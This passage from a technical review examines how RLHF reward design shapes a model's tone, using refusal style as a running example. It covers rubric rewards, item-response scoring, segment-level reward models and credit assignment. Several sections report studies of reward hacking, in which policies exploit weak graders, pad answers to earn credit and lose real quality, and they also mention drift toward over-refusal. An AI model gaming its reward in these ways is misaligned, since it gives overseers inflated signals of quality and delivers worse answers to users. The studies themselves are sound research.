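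| Result on the 81 validation prompts | Before | After 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 0.756 | 0.795 |
| Responses meeting every criterion | 21 | 30 |
| Average length in tokens | 1,097 | 733 |

Performance improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unresolved. This is encouraging for controlling how a model writes, but the breakdown is rough because the categories came from an exploratory keyword search. The criteria also tested for what each prompt requested rather than for one consistent tone.

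The gains look less certain because Rao and Callison-Burch evaluated ten checkpoints and reported the best one, using the same 81 prompts to choose it and to measure its improvement. By step 45, the average score had fallen to 0.629, well below its starting value. Responses were also longer in the last part of training than at the beginning.

As a check, they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The average score rose from 0.772 to 0.795, but the number of responses meeting every criterion rose only from 25 to 26. Scores improved on 25 prompts and fell on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because both the responses and the grader had changed, the check can't show whether the model had adapted to the original grader's scoring.

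### Inferring quality instead of adding points

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with Rubric Response Theory, a method adapted from educational testing that treats each criterion as a test question and each response as a student. Even when two students answer the same number of questions correctly, which ones they got right may indicate different levels of ability.

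Every response has an unknown quality, z, and every criterion has a difficulty, b_j, and a discrimination, a_j. The probability that a response meets a criterion is

P(criterion j met) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A response whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has an even chance of meeting it. With higher discrimination, the chance rises more steeply as quality improves. A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a prior that centres quality on zero.

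Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria with difficulties of −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and every discrimination and the prior's standard deviation are 1. If two responses each meet four criteria, adding points gives both 0.8. Rubric Response Theory gives about 0.71 to the response that misses the hardest criterion and about 0.56 to the one that misses the easiest. A good response should rarely miss an easy criterion, so missing one is stronger evidence of low quality.

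For tone, this could help or hurt. If nearly all refusals avoid lecturing, avoiding it is an easy criterion, and a lecture lowers the reward more than other faults do. But if 90% of refusals lecture, avoiding it is a hard criterion, and a lecture lowers the reward less, even though this is when the developer most wants to change the habit. The reward doesn't use the developer's own weights, because the method estimates how much a verdict indicates about quality rather than how much the developer cares about the criterion.

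The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality. That may be reasonable for scientific explanations, but warmth and brevity can conflict. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version that allows for several qualities could handle such trade-offs.

In tests on four sets of prompts with Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, Rubric Response Theory raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with adding up points. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so it is hard to tell whether the 1.7-point gain would recur. None of the tests measured tone separately.

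Depending on the model and data, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group. If the reward is a weighted sum of criterion verdicts, such a criterion has no effect on a GRPO update, whatever its weight.

### How models exploit rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two problems. A grader may give credit for a criterion the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important even if the grader applies it correctly.

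One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and another, with the same training settings, used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the training grader's verdicts.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. They calculated

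exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

The measure focuses on what the policy has just learned to do, so mistakes the grader already made about the original model don't affect it. It is also conservative, because it accepts a credit as valid if even one panel model agrees.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
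| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of new credits were false by this measure. The grader's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in exploitation.

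The researchers examined 53,447 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the grader accepted a response that met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, it assumed something that the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. Graders could make the same mistakes with tone criteria. For example, if the criterion is that a refusal "acknowledges the user's worry without giving unwanted advice", a grader might give credit to a refusal that acknowledges the worry but also gives unwanted advice.

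A better grader didn't fix gaps in the rubrics. For the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 points and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and the policy's success on them rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%, and success on them fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, but it suggests a particular risk for refusal style, because criteria such as "doesn't lecture" and "doesn't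 flatter" concern what to leave out.

### Which remedies helped

The strong grader was the most effective remedy in the study. With it, overall quality, judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak grader. The original models still scored higher in both subjects.

The researchers also developed a signal for when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how probable those responses are under the policy with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns the behaviour the rubric describes. When the gap stops narrowing, training has probably stopped helping. In the runs with the weak grader, this signal peaked near the same point as the panel's score, while the training grader's score never indicated that training should stop.

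Mahmoud and colleagues tested the signal on finished runs rather than using it to stop new ones. The signal also tracks the panel's score on the rubric, so it can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out. They propose changing the weights and adding more negative criteria, but didn't test either.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up criteria. In its medical experiment with Qwen3-4B, training on a weighted sum of rubric criteria raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

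The researchers could detect the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length alone didn't explain the damage, since cutting answers by 42% left the physicians' score about the same.

Their remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. This raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, which recovered over a third of the loss but left the model well below its starting score of 54.1.

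Suppose we group the tone rubric's criteria on lecturing, acknowledging worry and offering help. The refusal with the lecture then gets credit only for its clear statement and its apology, or 1.3 / 3.6 = 0.36. It no longer scores higher than the plain refusal, which also gets 0.36. But because the plain refusal makes no offer of help, it gets no credit for leaving out the lecture. Grouping removes the partial credit that probably helped OpenAI's models learn a refusal style they had almost never produced, so it may work better for a model that already meets most of the criteria than for one that meets few of them.

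*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the rubric itself by leaving out about 30% or 50% of the criteria during training. It uses the same selection for every response in a group to keep the comparison fair. This reduced reward hacking in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without measurably reducing performance on the training task. Without dropout, the models' style became repetitive and template-like late in training. Reweighting the criteria did worse than leaving them unchanged, so the reweighting that Mahmoud and colleagues propose may need care.

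In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes in the rubric before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another revises the rubric to catch the defect. Models trained with the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

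### Evidence about tone itself

None of these rubric experiments trains a model for a particular tone and then measures that tone separately. The nearest evidence is from open-ended writing, where training on rubrics seems to do less harm than in medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models compared responses from the original model and the rubric-trained model without seeing a rubric. Both preferred the original model for medical questions, but chose it in at most 1.4% of the writing comparisons. Both also preferred the trained model in general dialogue, though one did so only narrowly.

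*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revised the rubric's criteria during training, using a record of past failures and rubric changes. Its best results on two creative-writing benchmarks were 3.5 and 3.3 points above the strongest alternative. Those scores measure overall writing quality, so they can't show whether a developer could change one trait, such as the warmth of the prose, without changing anything else.

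*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, by Huang and colleagues (2025), also extends rubric training beyond medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues cite it as an example for open-ended reasoning and the humanities. OpenAI has also rewarded a "Nerdy" personality in its models, although the effect of a reward is harder to isolate in a product than in an experiment.

A developer could test a tone criterion directly by training two copies of a model on the same prompts and rubrics, with the criterion added for only one copy. People who hadn't seen the criterion could then rate the tone and usefulness of both models' responses. Repeating this with several weights on the criterion would show whether the developer can adjust tone by degrees.

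Such a reward would also need a grader that can judge tone. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash, the grader from their training run, on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with reference ratings. On a four-step scale of naturalness, it gave the exact rating 58% of the time and came within one step 93% of the time. Most of its wrong ratings were too high, and it rated 22 of the 30 "mostly natural" responses as "very natural". A policy trained on those ratings would gain little reward for improving a slightly stiff reply. The grader was worse at detecting wordiness, and caught only 2 of the 14 wordy responses.

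## Reward models that score each segment of a response

Rubric graders usually judge a response as a whole. Fine-Grained RLHF located errors within the text, but it needed people to mark errors by hand first. A cheaper approach trains a reward model to score each segment of a response using ordinary preference data, in which people only pick the better of two whole responses.

### Fitting local scores to overall preferences

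The reward model scores each segment of a response and combines the scores into one total. Training adjusts the segment scores so that the responses people preferred tend to have higher totals, so nobody has to label individual segments. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this method to score single tokens. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to short stretches of text.

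For a response y with T segments, where r_j is the score of segment j, Yin and colleagues take the average:

e(y) = (1/T) · Σ_j r_j

This average replaces the single score in the usual Bradley-Terry training objective.

If all the token scores are positive, summing them favours long responses, because every extra token raises the total. Yang and colleagues discuss three alternatives to the sum: the average; a soft maximum, which mostly reflects the best part of the text; and a soft minimum, which mostly reflects the worst.

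The choice could matter a great deal for tone. Suppose the four sentences of the refusal about a partner's locked phone score 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, with the lecture at 0.1, while every sentence of a plainer refusal scores 0.5. The refusal with the lecture has the higher average, 0.625 to 0.5, but the lower minimum. If people preferred the plainer refusal, a model that takes the minimum already ranks it higher. A model that takes the average would need different scores to do so, and training could lower the scores of the sentences around the lecture instead of the lecture's own. Yin and colleagues chose the average after looking at examples from their data, and they note that other datasets may need something else.

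### Why a token may be too small to judge

Tokens are often fragments of words, such as "Brit" or "redd", with little meaning of their own. Even whole words can be hard to judge without the text that follows, which the usual kind of reward model can't use when it scores each token. For example, "you should" might begin a lecture ("you should ask yourself why") or useful advice ("you should be able to reset it").

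Token scores are also noisy. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, report that they often have 10 to 100 times the variance of whole-response scores. They express the trade-off as

error = Σ_k Σ_(t in segment k) (r_t − r_k)² + c² · K

Here r_t is the reward that token t should receive, r_k is the score that its segment receives, K is the number of segments and c² is the variance of the noise. Smaller segments reduce the first term, because fewer tokens share a score that is wrong for them, but increase the second. The formula makes sense if a segment's score averages out independent errors in the scores of its tokens.

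Suppose a 40-token refusal has a 10-token lecture in the middle. The correct score is −1 for each token in the lecture and 0 for every other token, and c² is 0.25. Scoring the whole response once gives an error of 7.75, and scoring each token separately gives an error of 10. Scoring three segments, divided exactly where the lecture begins and ends, gives an error of 0.75.

It is hard to decide where to divide a response into segments. Punctuation is unreliable, as Li and colleagues show with the sentence "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect". The part before the comma looks like an error without the rest. Li and colleagues' method instead divides the text where the token reward jumps.

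Yin and colleagues instead cut it where a language model becomes uncertain. A model can usually predict the next token within a phrase, such as "trust" after "a serious breach of", but is less sure how a new phrase will begin. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. A new segment starts wherever H exceeds a cutoff, which was 1.75 in the main experiments. With natural logarithms, that is the uncertainty of an even choice among about six tokens. The model from before reinforcement learning makes these predictions, so the researchers can split the preference data once, before training the reward model.

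In one example, an answer to the question "What causes earthquakes?" repeats its last sentence several times. The segment model gives the repeated sentences consistently low scores, while a token-level model still gives high scores to some tokens inside them, even in the second repeat. Each word is still relevant and correct, and the fault only shows over a longer stretch of text. Repeated text is also easy to predict, so the entropy rule probably divides it into a few long segments, each with a single low score. This is only one example, and the researchers don't report how often either model detects repetition.

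Training a reward model differently can make its token scores more meaningful. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* tests ordinary reward models on the first halves of pairs of responses. One based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 51.1% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 92.6% for complete responses. The paper adds two penalties to the training objective, one pushing each token's score towards the final score and the other pushing it towards the next token's score. Accuracy on first halves rose to 84.7%, with almost no change on complete responses. When a response lists the Fibonacci numbers and gives 10 instead of 8, the new model's score drops sharply at the wrong number. Scores for single tokens can therefore be useful if they predict how the whole response will turn out.

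### From segment scores to rewards

PPO implementations usually normalise rewards by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. When each segment gets its own reward, this can make a model less polite. Yin and colleagues found that the opening segments of responses are often greetings and similar phrases, which tend to get low scores because they contain little information. If openings average 0.1, all segments average 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, an ordinary greeting gets a reward of (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.2, or −2. The policy then learns to leave greetings out, and the researchers call the result an "impolite LM".

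Their solution is to compare each segment with others at a similar place in the response. If p is the segment's position divided by the number of segments, they fit

mean(p) = w₁ · log p + b₁

standard deviation(p) = w₂ · log p + b₂

to a sample of 60,000 entries from the preference data, and normalise each score with the values for its position. The ordinary greeting now gets a reward of about 0. An apology at the start of a refusal would also be compared with other openings, although these come from every kind of response, so it could still lose out to openings that lead into a full answer.

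The last step divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens. In a ten-token segment with a reward of 0.5, each token gets 0.05. The total reward stays the same, but PPO receives feedback at every token.

PPO then maximises the sum of the normalised scores, whereas the reward model was trained to make the *average* score agree with people's preferences. These objectives can conflict, because adding a segment that scores 0.3 to a response that averages 0.5 lowers the average but raises the sum of the raw scores. Subtracting the typical score for the position reduces this problem, since a segment that scores below it then has a negative reward, but the two objectives still differ.

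### Results on general benchmarks

Yin and colleagues trained three small models with PPO, using reward models trained on 700,000 preference comparisons. Each cell below gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a GPT-4-series model compares the answers with a reference model's.

| Reward | Phi3-mini Instruct | Phi3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
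|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 18.89 / 25.1 | 14.93 / 14.5 | 16.31 / 10.4 |
| Whole response | 27.05 / 31.3 | 19.39 / 19.5 | 21.20 / 18.7 |
| Each token | 27.82 / 27.2 | 22.48 / 23.2 | 23.84 / 26.0 |
| Each segment | 31.05 / 34.0 | 26.19 / 28.5 | 25.11 / 30.4 |

Segment rewards did best throughout. Token rewards also beat whole-response rewards in five of the six comparisons, so they may be finer than ideal but still useful. Yang and colleagues report a larger gain for token rewards in a later update to their paper, from 36.6 to 49.3 on Arena-Hard with the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

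The segment model's leads over whole-response rewards on AlpacaEval, of 4 to 7 points, are better evidence than its leads on Arena-Hard, because the AlpacaEval score is adjusted for length and this Arena-Hard score isn't. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 2.7-point lead with Phi3-mini could be chance. The leads with the other two models are much larger, at 9.0 and 11.7 points, but there the segment-trained models also wrote longer answers.

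The researchers also tried a sentence-level reward with Phi3-mini. The resulting model scored 25.56 on AlpacaEval and 32.8 on Arena-Hard and produced the longest answers. But for this reward the researchers split the text at commas and colons as well as full stops, so the comparison is partly between two ways of dividing the text and doesn't show that a full sentence is too large a unit.

Two further runs with Phi3-mini help to explain the gains. In one, PPO scored segments with an ordinary reward model, which had only learned to score complete responses. Training lowered Phi3-mini's AlpacaEval result to 14.39, which fits the finding that an ordinary reward model's scores are close to noise partway through a response.

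In the other run, PPO received the segment model's average score as a single reward at the end. This gave 27.15 on AlpacaEval and 30.9 on Arena-Hard, about the same as an ordinary whole-response reward. The segment model doesn't seem to judge complete responses any better, so the gain comes from using its scores separately. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the reward is placed, because one run maximised an average and the other maximised a sum of normalised scores.

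Changes to the later steps had large effects too:

| Change to the segment method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| No normalisation | 19.64 | 29.9 | 2,446 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.34 | 31.3 | 2,420 |
| Segment reward not spread over tokens | 25.98 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
| Full segment reward repeated at every token | 26.34 | 23.0 | 1,795 |

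Without normalisation for position, segment rewards did worse on AlpacaEval than an ordinary whole-response reward, so much of the benefit depends on normalisation rather than on the segments themselves. Repeating the full reward for every token in a segment changes the total, since a 20-token segment then counts 20 times, and it made answers much shorter. Not spreading the reward across a segment's tokens gave the best Arena-Hard score and the longest answers. Segment cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25, which gave average segments of 10 to 22 tokens, worked much better than a cutoff of 1.5, which produced shorter segments.

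AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure which answer a judge prefers overall, not whether a developer can make refusals less preachy without changing anything else. The reward model doesn't give the developer a way to make that change, because it learned from overall preferences and has no separate score or weight for lecturing.

### Scoring sentences and rewriting responses

A sentence-level reward model from March 2025 scores each sentence and learns how to combine the scores. An attention mechanism sets each sentence's weight in the total, and the model trains on ordinary comparisons of responses. Its developers report a 2.7% improvement over a response-level model on RewardBench, a test of reward models. With learned weights, one lecturing sentence could greatly lower a refusal's total score, whereas a plain average would dilute its effect. The weights also make a sentence's score harder to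 interpret, since a very low score with a small weight may hardly affect the total.

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) use preference data to train a reward model that writes text. Given a prompt and either the response people chose or the one they rejected, the model learns to produce the chosen response.

During PPO, each token in the policy's response earns +1 until the response first differs from the reward model's version. After that, a token gets 0 if it matches what the reward model would have generated at that point and −1 if it doesn't. In the paper's example, the response begins "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need". Each token in the first sentence earns +1. The reward model would have continued with "You", so "If" gets −1. The next token, "you", matches and gets 0. The reward model would then have generated "don't", so "need" gets −1.

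This could identify a lecture by rewriting the refusal without it. But it can also penalise a good sentence merely for being worded differently.

The researchers tested whether the method prevents a drift towards refusing everything. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, but didn't count refusals. They inferred the drift from a separate reward model's score for helpfulness, which they call utility, and from MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversations. GPT-4 also compared the safety of each trained model's responses with those of the original model. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

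| Training | Utility | MT-Bench | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | −2.65 | 5.81 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward model | −12.23 | 5.23 | 0.60 |
| Rewriting model, token scores added into one reward | −8.22 | 5.49 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting model, separate token rewards | −4.03 | 5.51 | 0.81 |

Utility fell by 9.6 points with the ordinary reward model but by only 1.4 with token rewards, which also improved safety more. Under the ordinary reward, the standard deviation of the utility scores shrank from 3.49 to 1.25, as one would expect if the policy had settled on a stock refusal. But other kinds of unhelpful answer could produce the same pattern, and the MT-Bench differences are small for a test with 80 conversations. Counting refusals of harmless requests would have measured over-refusal more directly.

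The third row keeps the total reward the same and changes only where the policy receives it. At 7 billion parameters, giving the policy the sum of the token scores as a single reward avoided some of the loss in utility, and giving the scores separately avoided most of the rest. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the single total hardly helped, with a utility of −9.16 compared with −9.57 for the ordinary reward, while separate token rewards kept utility at −4.14. These results are better evidence that placing rewards at individual tokens helps than Yin and colleagues' comparison, where the total changed too.

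The method also reduced length bias. In a set of dialogue summaries, 61% of the preferred ones were the longer of the pair. Ordinary PPO raised the average length of the 7-billion-parameter model's summaries from 147 to 164, while the version with token rewards kept it at 145 and won more comparisons against the original model (81% compared with 54%). The scoring rule may partly explain the shorter summaries. Once a response has diverged from the reward model's version, further tokens can score only 0 or −1, so stopping early avoids penalties. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive scores, the models wrote nothing in 68.5% and 86% of cases.

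### Whether a low score marks the faulty sentence

In the earthquake example, the low scores fall on the repeated sentences, where the fault is. It doesn't follow that a low-scoring sentence is usually the faulty one, because people's choices constrain only the totals. The refusal about the phone could have either of these sets of scores:

| Sentence | One set | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.2 | 0.2 |
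| Statement of inability | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Lecture | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Offer of help | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second set, the statement of inability lowers the response's score and the lecture raises it. More data wouldn't necessarily show which set is right. As in potential-based shaping, adding the change in a potential Φ to each segment's score leaves every average and every predicted preference the same, provided that Φ is zero at the start and end of the response. Setting Φ to −0.6 just after the statement of inability and to zero elsewhere turns the first set into the second. Chen and colleagues, whose S2T-RLHF divides the score of a fixed reward model, likewise call credit assignment from one score "fundamentally underspecified".

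This is a bigger problem for diagnosis than for training. Under the second set, going straight from the statement of inability to the offer earns 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, while lecturing first earns 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. If PPO adds up the scores without discounting, the model still learns to skip the lecture. But a developer who used the scores to diagnose the refusal would blame the wrong sentence. Normalising by position could affect training too, because it divides different segments by different standard deviations.

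Researchers can check segment scores in mathematics, where people can label which step of a solution is wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compares models on ProcessBench, a benchmark with such labels. Four 8-billion-parameter models trained only on whether the final answer was correct had average F1 scores between 24.7 and 44.9. A model trained with labels on individual steps reached 78.3. It was also nine times as large, so the labels may not account for the whole gap, but even the best model trained on final answers often misidentified where the error was. According to the paper, a score partway through a response reflects how the response is expected to turn out, not the quality of the text so far. For example, an apology might score low only because it usually comes before a refusal.

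*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 2 to make small improvements to responses that people had rejected. The two responses in each pair then differ in only a few words, which makes it easier to tell which words the preference depends on. Training on these pairs with one score per response raised the win rate against a reference model from 46.5% to 51.2%. Adding token-level rewards raised it only to 51.6%, a difference well within the margin of error, so nearly all of the improvement came from the data. A Claude model also judged the results, and may have favoured the style of Claude's edits.

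A developer who cares about lecturing could build pairs of refusals that differ only in whether they contain a lecture, and ask people which they prefer. This would measure how much a lecture changes the total score. When people compare unrelated responses, that effect is mixed with the effects of all the other differences.

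## S2T-RLHF, which divides one score among sentences and words

A developer can also keep an ordinary reward model and divide the score it gives a whole response. This requires no new labels or further training of the reward model. Chen and colleagues do this in S2T-RLHF (short for sentence-to-token RLHF). They divide the score among sentences first, partly because they think people judge refusals and tone roughly a sentence at a time. Their baselines are two earlier methods, one that divides the score using attention and one that uses Shapley values.

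### Dividing a score by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among tokens using attention weights that the reward model already calculates. These weights set how much each token contributes to the model's internal representation of the text. The method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes the weights from the last layer at the point where the model produces its score. If a response scores 1.0 and a word has 3% of the attention, the word receives a reward of 0.03. This adds almost no computation.

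In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, an AI judge preferred ABC's answers to those from ordinary RLHF 69% of the time. The evidence that attention found the words that mattered is weaker. The average reward during this training was 5.78 with ordinary RLHF, 6.44 with the score spread evenly over all tokens, and 6.55 with ABC. Spreading the score evenly also kept training stable on long film reviews, where ordinary RLHF often failed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the policy some reward earlier, whichever words receive it.

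Attention weights can't be negative, so if a refusal has a positive score, its lecture earns positive reward like the rest of the text. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that other ways of tracing a score to its inputs could give negative credit but would take more computation.

### Dividing a score by Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing what a group earns together. Each member's share is the average amount it adds to the total when the members join in random order. In SCAR, the members are tokens, phrases or sentences, and the reward model scores versions of the response with some of them blanked out. If v(S) is the score with only the parts in S present, and N is the number of parts, the share of part i is

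Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't include i.

Here are some invented scores for a refusal with a statement of inability, a lecture and an offer of help:

| Sentences kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Inability | 0.5 |
| Lecture | 0 |
| Offer | 0.3 |
| Inability and lecture | 0.3 |
| Inability and offer | 1.2 |
| Lecture and offer | 0.3 |
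| All three | 1.0 |

The three sentences can be added in six orders. The lecture adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, or in the one where it follows only the offer. In the other three, it lowers the score by 0.2. Its share is the average over all six orders, −0.6 / 6 = −0.1. The same calculation gives 0.6 to the statement of inability and 0.5 to the offer, and the three shares add up to 1.0.

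Deleting the lecture from the full refusal would raise the score by 0.2, twice the size of the lecture's share. The share is smaller because it also averages over fragments that no assistant would send, so it depends heavily on how the reward model scores them. If the lecture on its own scored 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps because it sounds like a refusal, its share in the full response would rise to zero.

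Those fragment scores may be unreliable. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, object that Shapley values suit groups whose order doesn't matter, while the meaning of a text depends on the order of its tokens. They instead use the values to divide a reward among items in a list of recommendations. SCAR keeps the remaining parts in their original order, which partly answers this objection.

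SCAR can at least give negative credit. On dialogue, its average test reward was 7.31, compared with 6.93 for ordinary RLHF, and an AI judge preferred its answers in 56.3% of comparisons with RLHF and 54.9% of those with ABC. Spreading the score evenly gave only 6.17 in this experiment, so it does not reliably help.

### How a division can hide part of a lecture's cost

Chan et al. and Cao et al. both argue that their methods leave the best policy unchanged because the divided rewards add up to the original score. The rewards do add up to that score, but a sentence's Shapley share depends on what follows it, and PPO doesn't credit a choice with its effect on earlier rewards.

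Suppose the policy has written the statement of inability and can either lecture next or go straight to the offer. If it lectures, the remaining rewards are −0.1 and 0.5, which total 0.4. If it skips the lecture, two sentences share the score of 1.2, with 0.7 for the statement and 0.5 for the offer, so the remaining reward is 0.5.

PPO therefore applies a penalty of only 0.1 for lecturing, although lecturing lowers the score by 0.2. The other 0.1 is taken from the share given to the statement of inability, which no longer affects how PPO adjusts the choice to lecture. For dialogue, Cao and colleagues divided only 80% of the score and left the rest at the end, which would raise the penalty to 0.12. ABC has a similar problem, since its shares also depend on the finished response.

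*RED* (2024) avoids this by giving each token the change in score that it causes, as the toxicity reward in Fine-Grained RLHF did for sentences. With the scores above, the rewards after the statement add up to −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5 if the model lectures and 0.7 if it doesn't, so PPO applies the full 0.2 penalty for lecturing.

### Why S2T-RLHF starts with sentences

ABC and SCAR can both assign credit to single tokens. Chen and colleagues argue that token-level credit is too fine-grained when people have compared only whole responses. The reward model's score is noisy, and dividing it among hundreds of tokens can turn that noise into large, arbitrary differences in credit. Li and colleagues also found token-level rewards noisy.

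S2T-RLHF argues for using sentences on the grounds that people typically judge responses in units of meaning. A reader notices whether a claim is correct, a refusal is appropriate or the tone is safe and helpful, and one token rarely determines any of these. The study doesn't test this claim, but Fine-Grained RLHF gives it some support, because its annotators agreed much more often on which sentences had errors than on the exact words.

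S2T-RLHF still weights tokens differently, but only within each sentence's share of the score. The researchers want to divide the score fairly among sentences, so that one prominent sentence doesn't receive nearly all of it. Within a sentence, they want to favour the words that matter most, such as names, numbers and negations.

### How the method divides the score

The method first changes one sentence at a time and rescores the whole response. The main text describes replacing the sentence with alternative versions, but the appendix explains that each version is the original sentence with one word removed. The method uses at most three versions per sentence. For each one, it records the fall in score and the change in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

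It then estimates an influence vector for the sentence, v_i, which describes how changes in the embedding relate to changes in the score. The estimate comes from ridge regression, which fits the observations while keeping the vector small:

v_i = the v that minimises Σ_k (ΔR_ik − v · δ_ik)² + λ|v|²

ΔR_ik is the fall in score when version k replaces sentence i, and δ_ik is the change in the embedding. The token representations in the experiment have 3,584 dimensions. If the sentence embeddings are the same size, three deletions give very little information about the vector.

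Deleting single words is also a poor way to measure how a lecture affects a refusal's score. Without "trust", the lecture about the partner's phone would describe reading private messages as "a serious breach of, and you should ask yourself why". The refusal still contains the lecture, and its score may fall because of the broken grammar. Removing the whole sentence would be more informative, but the procedure discards any version that does this.

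The third step divides the total by a rule based on Nash bargaining. In that theory, several parties divide a joint gain so as to maximise the product of their benefits, which makes it costly to leave anyone with almost nothing. Here the parties are sentences. Each has a positive coefficient b_i, and its benefit u_i measures how well its influence vector aligns with the weighted sum of all the vectors:

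u_i = v_i · Σ_j b_j v_j

The method repeatedly adjusts the coefficients until u_i · b_i = 1 for every sentence. Sentence i then receives a fraction u_i / Σ_j u_j of the total score.

In the simplest case, where the influence vectors are all at right angles to each other, the condition becomes |v_i|² · b_i = 1 / b_i, so b_i = 1 / |v_i| and u_i = |v_i|. Each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector. If the statement, lecture and offer have vectors of length 2, 1 and 2, their shares of a total of 1.0 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

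The lecture's share is positive even if the lecture lowers the score. If every measured change in score had the opposite sign, all the influence vectors would reverse and the shares would stay the same. The rule measures how much a sentence changes the score, but not whether it raises or lowers it. It also sets a small positive minimum for every benefit, so all the shares have the same sign as the total. S2T-RLHF therefore has the same limitation as ABC and lacks SCAR's ability to assign negative credit.

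Finally, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It reads the representation of each token and produces a positive number, a_t. The token's weight within the sentence is

c_t = a_t / Σ_k a_k

so the weights add up to one. This is the average of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to model uncertain proportions. The network learns alongside the policy during reinforcement learning, and no label ever tells it which words people cared about.

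### From shares to advantages

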